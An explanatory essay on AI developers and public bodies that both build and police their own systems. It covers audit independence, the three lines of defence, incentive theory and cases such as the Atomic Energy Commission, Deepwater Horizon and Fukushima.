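# Institutions that both develop and police their own AI systems

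## What does it mean for an institution to police its own AI?

A self-policing institution builds, buys or runs an AI system and also judges whether that system is safe and lawful. The companies that train the most capable models test those models themselves and choose when to release them. Government agencies approve the AI they use, and armed forces test their own weapons. Outsiders take part in some of this, mostly by invitation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that when AI developers show outsiders non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' findings.

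The usual remedy is separation of functions, which means that one group builds a system and another group, with different superiors, checks it. The two groups can belong to the same institution or to different ones. Almost everyone accepts the principle, but they disagree about how much separation is enough and how outsiders could tell.

### Four forms

The most familiar form is an AI company with a safety team. Engineers train a model, the safety team tests it for dangerous abilities and faulty behaviour, and executives responsible for both revenue and safety decide when to launch it. The safety team is an internal checking unit, a team whose job is to test, review or block the work of other teams in the same institution. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, both have such units.

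An agency that approves the AI it uses is a less obvious case, because a tax office or a benefits agency seldom trains a model. It buys one, builds a service around it, and then itself certifies that the service is fit for the public. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that Britain's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without saying how independent they have to be.

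A military that tests its own systems holds more of the roles at once. It writes the requirement, pays the contractor, runs the trials, asks its own lawyers whether the weapon is legal, and deploys it. Secrecy often keeps outsiders from repeating any of those steps.

A ministry that promotes an industry while testing its products also has a stake in the results, even though it does not own the models. When the law requires a public body both to promote an activity and to regulate it (a dual mandate), a bad test result makes the activity harder to promote. Milder versions of this conflict exist without such a law. Britain, for example, set up its AI Security Institute, which tests models before release but does not regulate them, inside the department responsible for science, innovation and technology.

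### One model, from training to accident

While a company is developing a new general-purpose model, the researchers who build it also do most of the checking. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) places the lowest level of responsibility for risk with the senior researchers who lead individual projects, and the ultimate responsibility with the executive in charge of research or product development. The same person may therefore build the model, check it and make the decisions about it. Outsiders are mostly not involved at this stage, even though a thief could steal the model, or an employee could misuse it, before any customer has used it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes this period of internal use as largely beyond the reach of current external checks.

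Testing involves more people. Some staff measure what the model can do, while a red team, a group that deliberately attacks or stresses a system to find its faults, tries to break its safeguards. The company may also bring in an outside evaluator, a separate organisation that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside organisations received early versions of GPT-5. Those working on cybersecurity and biological risks tried it with and without its safeguards, and several others could read the model's written reasoning. Sometimes outsiders review the company's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, because few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated the experiments. OpenAI decided which of the reviewers' recommendations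 to adopt and gave its reasons for declining the rest.

Such testing can change a product even when the tester has no power over the launch. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found in pre-release tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A company's executives decide whether to release a model. They usually judge it against the company's own safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a given level. The evidence goes into a risk report, a written argument that the danger from the company's models is at a stated level. In the European Union, companies that sign the *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) must give a similar document, called a "Model Report", to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. The report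 must justify why the risks are acceptable and include the test results and any available reports from outside evaluators. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete it. The reporting measure does not require the company to wait for the Office's opinion. At launch, management holds stop authority, which is the formal power to delay or block a launch or use rather than only advise on it.

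Once the model is in use, the company watches for misuse and keeps changing the product, so test results soon become outdated. Brundage and colleagues think that some audit findings could mislead within days or weeks. Customers also build their own systems on top of the model. If one of those customers is an agency or an army, it becomes a second self-policing institution and does its own checks, relying on earlier tests that it did not run.

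When something goes wrong, the regulator again starts from the company's own account. The *Code of Practice* requires the company to send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must also investigate the root cause.

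### First, second and third parties

Product certifiers classify checks by who performs them, using terms from the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020). In a first-party check, an organisation examines what it provides. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the thing being checked, as a buyer does. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The standard also includes a note that is important for AI, which is that a check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on the provider's behalf and under its control.

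Which label applies depends on what is being examined. An army that tests a drone it has bought is a second party to the manufacturer. But if the tests examine whether the army's own use of the drone is safe and lawful, the army is the provider and its tests are first-party. An institution that buys AI instead of building it is therefore still policing itself when it examines its own use of that AI.

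Writers on AI do not keep to the standard's usage. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a second-party audit is one that a contractor, such as a big consultancy, carries out for the developer. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) also applies the term to a check by another team in the same organisation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts audits by outside contractors as self-assessment unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a hired consultant a third party, even though the pay arrangement may disqualify the work as external oversight. The same consultancy doing the same job for an AI company can therefore be a first, second or third party depending on the paper, so a company's announcement of "third-party testing" means little unless the reader knows the terms of the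 contract.

### The three lines of defence

The most common scheme for separating functions inside large organisations is the "three lines of defence". It became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of whom said that their organisation followed it. He uses the version in the *Three Lines Model* (2020) of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which dropped "of defence" from the name. The institute's *Statements of Position* page has a text updated in July 2026, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is the same.

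The first line is the operating staff, who make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is a risk function, which includes people such as compliance officers, security specialists and a chief risk officer. They help, monitor and challenge the operating staff. The third line, internal audit, examines whether everyone else is managing risk properly. It answers to the board, which hires and fires the head of audit and can meet that person without management present.

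Applied to an AI company, Schuett's version puts research leads and product managers in the first line, the risk and legal teams in the second, and an internal audit team in the third. Medium-sized AI labs usually had no internal audit team when he wrote. He observes that technical safety, ethics and governance teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, although they look like a risk function, and he leans against giving them that job. The EU's *Code of Practice* follows the same pattern. A larger company can show that it has divided responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors the risks does not also run research or product development.

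According to the IIA, a risk function is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting line, because its work is part of how management decides. Internal audit stays independent by making no management decisions. Launching a model is a management decision, so by the IIA's reasoning, an auditor with the authority to stop launches would no longer be an independent judge of them. If anyone below the board and the chief executive can block a launch, it will probably be someone in the risk function, who works for management.

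It is hard to say how well any of this works. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk, though some evidence supports internal audit by itself. Critics complain that putting several people in charge leaves nobody in charge. AI companies have also adopted only parts of the scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, 0% for a central risk function because its framework mentions none. G42 got 25% for internal audit because it promises independent internal audits of whether it complies with its own policy, but not of whether the policy catches the right risks. More generally, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence in late 2025 that assurance at the leading developers extended to governance or to compliance with safety frameworks.

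In the IIA's model, external assurance providers are a further check after all three lines. They are separate from the organisation and are brought in when the law requires it or when the board or management asks. The IIA's *Joint Paper* with INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, includes those offices among the external assurance providers for public bodies. But Schuett notes that external auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and that an audit usually covers a single point in time.

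### Independence in fact and in appearance

Government auditors in the United States have long had to meet two tests of independence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of the federal government, requires them to be "free both in fact and appearance" from personal, external and organisational impairments (*Government Auditing Standards*, Amendment No. 3, 2002). Independence in fact means that nothing compromises the auditor's judgement. Under GAO's guidance on the standard, independence in appearance depends on what a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts would conclude.

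Independence in fact and independence in appearance do not always go together. A tester whose bonus depends on the launch date may be honest, and so independent in fact, but no informed outsider should take that on trust. An evaluator with its own name and offices may look independent to a casual reader even though its staff worry about the next contract. GAO's test is meant to catch this second case, but it works only if outsiders can learn the relevant facts, and AI companies' contracts with evaluators are mostly private.

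Independence also comes in degrees. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade control of the checker from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, and a second team in the same reporting line scores 1. A separate organisation paid by the examined party scores 2, the grade they give most third-party audits of algorithms today. A checker scores 3 if someone other than the examined party appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable rights of access.

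Even a checker at the top of that scale may miss the same faults as the builder, especially when the checker is itself an AI system running on the same underlying model. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, if the builder and the checker each miss a certain fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). For example, if p = 0.2, both miss the fault 4% of the time when their misses are uncorrelated, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1, which is the same as having no checker. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore also grade how much technology the two sides share and whether the examined party could have altered the evidence, and they use the lowest grade for the whole audit.

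### Six features for comparing arrangements

The word "independent" is too broad to be useful for comparing real arrangements. It is more useful to ask who appoints the checker, who can remove it, who pays it, and what it can see, stop, and publish. The table applies these six questions to a head of internal audit under the IIA's 2020 model and to an outside tester under the terms that OpenAI published in November 2025.

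| Feature | Head of internal audit (IIA) | Outside tester (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The board | OpenAI |
| Who can remove it | The board | No rule in the published terms |
| Who pays it | The organisation, under an audit plan that the board approves and resources | OpenAI offers money or free use of its models; some testers decline |
| What it can see | All the people, resources and data that it needs | Models meant for release by default; more when the test requires it |
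| What it can stop | Nothing, since it takes no management decisions | Nothing in the published terms |
| What it can publish | Reports go to the board and management | Research that OpenAI has reviewed and approved in writing |

Neither the internal auditor nor the outside tester can stop a launch. The auditor sees far more, and the board protects it from angry executives, but its reports stay inside the company. The tester can sometimes speak publicly, but only with the permission of the company it tested. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on the result. Those assurances address the crudest kinds of pressure, but OpenAI still chooses its testers. This is close to what people in finance call issuer-pays, where the party being judged chooses and pays the judge. Some embedded evaluators, outsiders whose staff work inside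 the developer with access to internal systems, may see nearly as much as an internal auditor, and the other five questions apply to them too.

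## Why would combining the two jobs distort judgement, and when might it help?

A self-policing institution can make bad safety decisions even when nobody in it is careless or dishonest. The simplest reason is that most of the damage falls on people outside it.

### Harm that falls on others

Suppose launching an AI system brings its developer a gain of 100, and a serious failure would cost 1,000. The developer would bear 200 of that cost through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and everyone else would bear the other 800. If p is the probability of failure, the developer's expected gain is 100 − 200p, so launching is profitable whenever p is below 50%. Society's expected gain is 100 − 1,000p, which is positive only when p is below 10%.

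At a risk of 30%, launching has an expected gain of 40 for the developer and an expected loss of 200 for society. Even if both sides agree on the risk, they disagree about whether to launch because they face different losses.

The example leaves out what customers gain. If the launch were worth 300 to society and only 100 to the developer, society would accept risks of up to 30% and the gap would be smaller. But the gap widens as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the launch were worth 100 to both, and a failure cost society 10,000 but the developer still only 200, the developer's limit would stay at 50% while society's fell to 1%. Agencies and armies don't profit from a launch, but they may get the credit for a new system while other people suffer most of the harm from its mistakes.

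### Work that nobody can count

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens when one person has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In their main example, a teacher who is paid for test scores has a reason to drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity or creative thinking, which the test does not measure.

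In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus rate for the measured task is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task adds to the difficulty of extra work on the other. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. When the tasks do not compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is zero and the employer should pay a bonus rate equal to the full value, B₁. If instead B₁ and B₂ are both 10 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.8, the best bonus rate is only 2. If B₂ rises to 20, the best rate is −6, so the employer would do better to penalise the measured task than to reward it. When the measurement is noisy and the worker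 dislikes risk, the best rate moves closer to zero.

An AI company can easily count its launches and revenue, but not the accidents that careful testing prevented. An engineer who earns a bonus for launches and also checks the product will therefore tend to check too little. Rewarding a safety score instead would help only if the score were hard to game. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own rating.

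The model suggests two remedies. One is a flat salary, which is the best contract when the unmeasured task is essential. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. The other is to give hard-to-measure tasks to one person and easy-to-measure tasks to another, so that the employer can pay strong bonuses for the measured work without drawing effort away from the rest. This is a formal argument for separating functions, and it holds even if nobody has a conflict of interest beyond limited time. But Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that some tasks cannot be separated, since a worker can often trade care for speed within a single job. Engineers, for example, decide how careful to be as they write code, and a separate safety team cannot take over that decision.

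### Pressure, omission and wishful thinking

Checkers report to superiors who may not want to hear what they find. Drawing on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies, the criminologist John Braithwaite concludes in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) that voluntary programmes stop violations that cost the company money or make no difference to it. They also stop some that are profitable in the short term, because managers want staff to take the rules seriously. But companies commonly ignore recommendations that would cost them more. A checker who expects managers to ignore or punish a warning may soften it without being asked.

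A new superior can change how much checking happens even if the rules and most of the staff stay the same. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) gives the example of Michael Connolly, whom President Reagan appointed general counsel of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1981. Connolly was sympathetic to industry and the commission's culture was not, but its litigation fell almost immediately and rose just as abruptly when he left. Laws often protect the heads of regulators from dismissal for this reason, though many scholars think control of the budget matters more.

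An institution that runs its own tests also chooses which results outsiders see. One American drug executive told Braithwaite that the company instructed its officers to answer only the questions government inspectors asked. An Australian executive said that if the company fudged a research result, it was the health department's job to find out. Selective disclosure can mislead even when every statement in a report is true.

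Motivated reasoning is harder to detect because the people doing it believe their own conclusions. They examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. At one drug company, the laboratory routinely found the company's products to be at full strength. The quality manager suspected that staff who got a result of 80% would assume the test was wrong and write down 100%, and secretly added weak samples to find out whether staff would catch them.

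A small asymmetry of this kind can matter a great deal. Suppose a safety test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. The team repeats the test whenever the model fails, but never when it passes, and keeps the second result. A dangerous model now passes 36% of the time instead of 20%, even though the team may have had a plausible excuse for every repeat. Braithwaite's stories come from confidential interviews, so they illustrate how such distortions arise but not how common they are.

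### What an independent checker would change

In the launch example, suppose the true risk is 30% and the checker's bonus depends on the launch. The checker reports 15%, and the developer launches. The developer then gives the checker a fixed salary and secure tenure, and the checker reports 30%. The executives on the launch side have a limit of 50%, so they still launch.

An honest report changes the decision only if the true risk is above the developer's 50% limit and the old checker would have reported a risk below it. If the risk is between 10% and 50%, where the developer and society disagree, the decision stays the same. Better pay and tenure for the checker correct the risk estimate but not the developer's limit, which depends on who bears the losses from a failure.

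The outcome would change if the checker had stop authority and instructions to block any launch with a risk above 10%, or if the developer had to pay the full 1,000, which would lower its own limit to 10%. But stop authority can create the opposite bias. A checker who takes the blame for failures and gets no credit for successes may block a launch with a 5% risk, even though society would expect to gain 50 from it.

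### Public bodies with several goals

The same problem appears in government, where staff don't earn bonuses for launching products. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies the multitask model to American federal agencies and predicts that an agency will neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if the agency's staff want what Congress wants and the agency has not started to serve an industry instead of the public.

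Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which must manage the national forests for timber, recreation, grazing, water and wildlife. Timber is easy to count, and the Service judged its field staff partly by whether they met timber quotas. Until 2000, its planning rules required a specific figure for timber sales but set much vaguer standards for wildlife and floodplains. The Service took years to change its priorities after Congress passed laws that emphasised the other goals. Biber acknowledges other possible explanations. Members of Congress pressed for more timber, and timber sales paid for part of the Service's budget. The case fits his theory but doesn't prove that measurement was the main cause.

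Biber thinks that splitting such an agency, the obvious remedy, will often be impractical. If separate agencies ran logging, grazing and recreation in the same forest, they would have to coordinate constantly, and whoever coordinated them would face the same conflict that the single agency did. Congress can instead have a second agency monitor the first, with the power either to block its decisions or only to comment on them. Biber expects the power to block to be more effective but also more expensive, partly because of litigation.

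Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, is more sympathetic to combined mandates. A review of his book by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, which he co-directs, reports that regulators that also had non-regulatory jobs generally did worse at meeting their goals. In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018), he traces much of the harm to agencies that have to support and restrain the same people or companies, and whose staff are less sure of their priorities. A safety team that must help launch a product but also be ready to stop it is in a similar position. However, these findings are correlations, and governments may give several mandates to agencies whose work was already difficult.

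Carrigan (2017) argues in *Structured to Fail?* that combining the jobs is sometimes better than separating them. His formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) explains why. Two goals can conflict even though the work behind them needs close coordination, and that need is greatest when confusion about priorities does the most damage. Separating the work inside one agency also weakens coordination. In Carrigan's account of the US offshore drilling agency, poor coordination hurt revenue collection more than anything else did.

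The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, illustrates both sides. Carrigan's earlier dissertation, also called *Structured to Fail?* (2012), recounts that the Fed's defenders told Congress in 2010 that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy and to lend in a crisis. Critics replied that it might use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own failures as a supervisor. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed but created a new vice chairman to oversee it. An AI developer has a similar reason to keep its builders and testers close together, because the testers need to know how the builders trained the model and the builders need to know how it fails.

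*When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that firms pursuing efficiency and quality together can discover changes that improve both. Firms whose staff often coordinate face to face handle the drawbacks of having two goals more easily than firms that coordinate through information technology.

### The case for self-policing

The best argument for self-policing is that insiders can find more, because they know the product and where colleagues are likely to have hidden problems. Braithwaite compared two kinds of inspection at an American drug company's factory in Australia. The government sent one inspector for one day a year and gave notice. The company's headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time, which adds up to at least 30 person-days a year.

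Insiders can also use methods that outsiders cannot. Government inspectors had no legal authority to plant weak samples in a production run, as the suspicious quality manager did. At another company, a medical director suspected that a scientist had run 10 trials of a drug and invented the other 90. The director could quietly check how many animals and how much of the drug the scientist had used, before the scientist could pour the unused drug down the sink.

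Speed is another advantage. A government rule has to suit every company in an industry and can take years to draft, whereas a company can change its own rules as soon as it discovers a danger. Speed matters especially in AI, where test results go out of date quickly.

Insiders can often fix a fault before it becomes a dispute. A tester who finds a problem can show it to the engineer responsible, who can correct it the same day without admitting anything to a regulator or a court. Companies sometimes act even on faults that nobody outside would have noticed. One drug firm rejected a slightly too strong batch that the regulator would probably have missed, because the quality director wanted staff to see that the firm took its specifications seriously.

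People may also take correction better from someone who has done their job. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) cites a study in which construction workers listened more readily to fellow workers about safety than to safety engineers. But this goodwill has limits, as when a production manager in Guatemala told Braithwaite that the quality auditors from headquarters were "a pain in the ass".

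Braithwaite's examples of thorough inspection come from some of the more reputable drug companies, so they show what self-policing can achieve, which may be much more than it usually does. He also says that companies may be better able than governments to police corporate conduct, but no more willing.

### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite's proposal, which he and the legal scholar Ian Ayres developed further in 1992, is meant to keep the insiders' knowledge and supply the missing willingness. Each company writes its own safety rules. The public can comment on them, and a government agency approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company then pays for its own independent inspection group, and government inspectors check that the group is competent and tough. Breaking the company's approved rules is against the law. Companies too small to afford an inspection group still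 get ordinary government inspections.

The most important part is a duty to report. Management can still overrule the inspection group, but whenever it does, the head of compliance must tell the government agency, and failing to do so is a crime.

In the launch example, launching at a risk of 10% is still worth 80 to the developer (100 − 20). To deter launches above that level of risk, the expected penalty for overruling the checker must be at least 80. A fine of 80 is enough if the checker reports every overruling and the agency always acts, but the fine has to be 800 if the agency finds out only one time in ten.

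The scheme therefore depends on a credible outside threat. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators begin with persuasion, move to harsher measures when a company does not cooperate, and ease off when it does. They argue that the tougher the final sanction is, the less often the regulator will need to use it. But companies have to believe that the regulator would use it. A large AI developer may not notice a small fine, and it may doubt that a government would ever shut down one of the country's leading companies.

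The regulator also needs enough expertise to recognise weak rules when a company submits them. Close cooperation between regulators and companies can lead to capture, so Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups a formal role. They also cite work by Viscusi and Zeckhauser showing that stricter standards can make overall safety worse, because more companies may break the rules and risk the penalty as compliance becomes more expensive.

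### What the theories predict

The most informative cases will be institutions that made their checkers independent but let the same people keep making the launch decision. If safety improved, distorted estimates were probably a large part of the problem. If the checkers became more candid but the launches continued, the problem was more like the one in the launch example.

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
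|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on others | Institutions accept more risk when outsiders bear more of the damage, even if their estimates are accurate | They are just as cautious whoever bears the damage |
| Multitask model (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Checking declines when the same people earn rewards for output, and recovers when they get flat pay or someone else does the checking | Rewards for output make no difference to checking |
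| Pressure, omission and motivated reasoning | Managers ignore expensive warnings, and errors in internal reports mostly favour launching | Errors are equally common in both directions |
| Agencies with several goals (Biber) | Agencies neglect the goals that are hard to measure, even without industry pressure | Neglect follows political pressure, whatever is easy to measure |
| Benefits of coordination (Carrigan) | Splitting an agency reduces conflict but makes some of its work worse | Splits improve safety and nothing else suffers |
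| Enforced self-regulation (Ayres and Braithwaite) | Self-policing works while outsiders can learn of overruled warnings and punish them, and weakens when that threat fades | Self-policing works equally well without a threat |

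## What happened when government agencies both promoted and regulated a technology?

In 1954 the US Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep making nuclear weapons, encourage companies to build nuclear power plants, and protect the public from those plants. For the next twenty years the same five-member commission both promoted and licensed the industry, which makes the AEC a good test of the theory that a dual mandate distorts safety decisions.

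### The Atomic Energy Commission

The commissioners got safety advice from AEC staff and from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. Both groups reviewed each reactor application, but neither had the authority to stop one.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much more complex design than those in earlier applications, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee told the commissioners privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners granted a "conditional" permit by three votes to one. *A Short History of Nuclear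 Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that Commissioner Harold Vance admitted the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". Ten years later part of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, though nobody was hurt.

The AEC's staff had been more optimistic than the advisers because the utilities promised to run tests that would settle the open questions. The commissioners preferred the estimate that let the project go ahead. Vance's explanation suggests that they also accepted more uncertainty than usual for the sake of the programme.

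Congress then considered splitting the AEC. Congressional staff advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, in 1957, Congress gave the advisory committee a permanent legal basis, ordered the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licence applications, and required public hearings on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three measures. The AEC now had more independent checkers, but the commissioners who promoted the industry still made the decisions.

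The dispute over emergency core cooling tested this arrangement. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors at least four times as powerful as any they had run. In a small plant, engineers expected the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactive material even if the core melted, but an AEC task force concluded in 1967 that the building might fail in a large plant. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks.

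The AEC had little evidence that these systems worked. It was building a test reactor in Idaho, but the project kept falling behind, partly because the AEC moved money from safety research to the breeder programme. Its own regulatory staff and the advisory committee complained about this. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a mock core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

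The tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail, because the model differed so much from a real reactor. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. News of them could have slowed licensing and weakened support for the breeder. In June 1971 the AEC published interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The rules would have forced some plants to run at lower peak temperatures, but scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the outside critics' doubts. The AEC then held hearings that took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, after which it made small but important changes.

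The 1957 reforms therefore helped only in part. The advisory committee was the first to warn that a reactor core could melt through the containment building, and it kept pressing for more research. But it had no control over the budget or the final decision, and it could not stop the AEC from withholding results.

The AEC's job of promoting nuclear power also affected which hazards it was willing to regulate. Nuclear plants discharged warm water that could harm fish. The AEC said it had no legal authority over these discharges, and the courts agreed. But it opposed bills that would have given it that authority, unless fossil-fuel plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive.

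Leadership made some difference before the law changed. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles". He and his colleagues also decided not to appeal a court ruling that required fuller environmental reviews. Walker and Wellock call the results of his efforts mixed at best, and critics kept attacking the dual mandate.

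### A separate nuclear regulator

President Nixon asked Congress for a new licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–1974, partly because he hoped it would license plants faster. A law dated 11 October 1974 split the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and a different agency took over energy research and development.

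Four years later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The emergency cooling worked, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle. About half of the core melted, although very little radioactivity escaped.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work. The commission saw the AEC's old attitudes in key officials below the top level. The NRC was reluctant to apply new standards to plants that already had licences, and it seldom used its limited power to impose fines. It could also postpone a difficult problem by labelling it "generic", meaning that it affected many plants. No individual plant then had to solve the problem before getting its licence.

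Other failures had little to do with promotion, and separating the regulator from the promoter does not help much with faults that both overlook. Regulators and companies had concentrated on equipment and on breaks in large pipes, and neglected small faults and human error. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system warned that operators in an earlier accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but nobody did. The NRC had no systematic way to look for patterns in plants' operating records.

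Separation also had a drawback. Strict rules prevented the NRC's commissioners from discussing licensing issues with some of their key staff, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island thought the NRC applied these rules too severely. The President's Commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. President Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chairman more power.

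The split removed the AEC's most obvious conflict of interest, since the NRC's commissioners had no breeder programme to protect, although staff habits took longer to change. Walker and Wellock judge that development goals could no longer override safety decisions so easily. They were writing as the NRC's historians, so their judgement deserves some caution, but it fits the change in the law.

### The Minerals Management Service

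The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the US Interior Department, sold offshore drilling leases, collected royalties, and regulated rig safety. On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, and started a spill of about 4.9 million barrels. A month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the break-up of MMS. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) notes that the break-up implied a belief that separate agencies would have made the accident less likely.

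The bureau already had a bad reputation. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported in 2008 that about a third of the staff in a Colorado royalty office had accepted gifts from oil companies. Some had used illegal drugs or had sexual relationships with people from the industry. A second report, published a month after the blowout, described an inspector in the Lake Charles, Louisiana, district who inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company.

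These scandals explain less about the disaster than they seem to. The Colorado staff sold oil that companies had handed over in place of cash royalties and had no role in rig safety. The New Orleans district, not Lake Charles, handled the well that blew out. Officials can also take gifts at an agency with a single mandate. An older warning is more relevant. Six years before the blowout, a consultant reported that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, and MMS required no changes, according to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010).

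Carrigan disputes that the structure of MMS was the main cause. In his account, the bureau had already separated revenue collection from drilling oversight internally. Its revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, while most of the staff who oversaw drilling dealt with the Gulf. The two programmes had different heads, and only the bureau's director and deputies had authority over both. If royalty revenue distorted safety inspections, it had to do so through those few people.

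That is a good reply to the claim that royalty collection corrupted safety, but it does not cover leasing. The same offshore programme sold the leases, approved the drilling and inspected the rigs, so its managers still had to both expand and restrain drilling.

Political pressure is another explanation. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post on Middlebury College's website, argues that MMS was not primarily to blame. The post points out that when MMS hurried BP's permits through, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same politicians. This does not excuse MMS, since resisting such pressure is part of a safety regulator's job, but it suggests that reorganising the agency would solve only part of the problem.

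Salazar gave leasing, safety and revenue to three different bodies, so the safety inspectors' director no longer also had to sell leases. But all three bodies stayed in the Interior Department, and Salazar made the change by his own order instead of asking Congress for a law. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the Trump administration merged two offshore bureaus in July 2026, and that Democrats and environmentalists objected that this reversed key reforms made after Deepwater Horizon. In *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026), senior lawmakers warn that the merger could weaken oversight. It is too early to know whether it has. By contrast, the split between nuclear promotion and regulation, which Congress wrote into law, has lasted half a century and survived attempts to dismantle the NRC in the early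 1980s.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Britain's AI Security Institute is now in a similar position, though a milder one. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. TEPCO and the nuclear regulator, NISA, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to prepare, but gave it no specific instructions.

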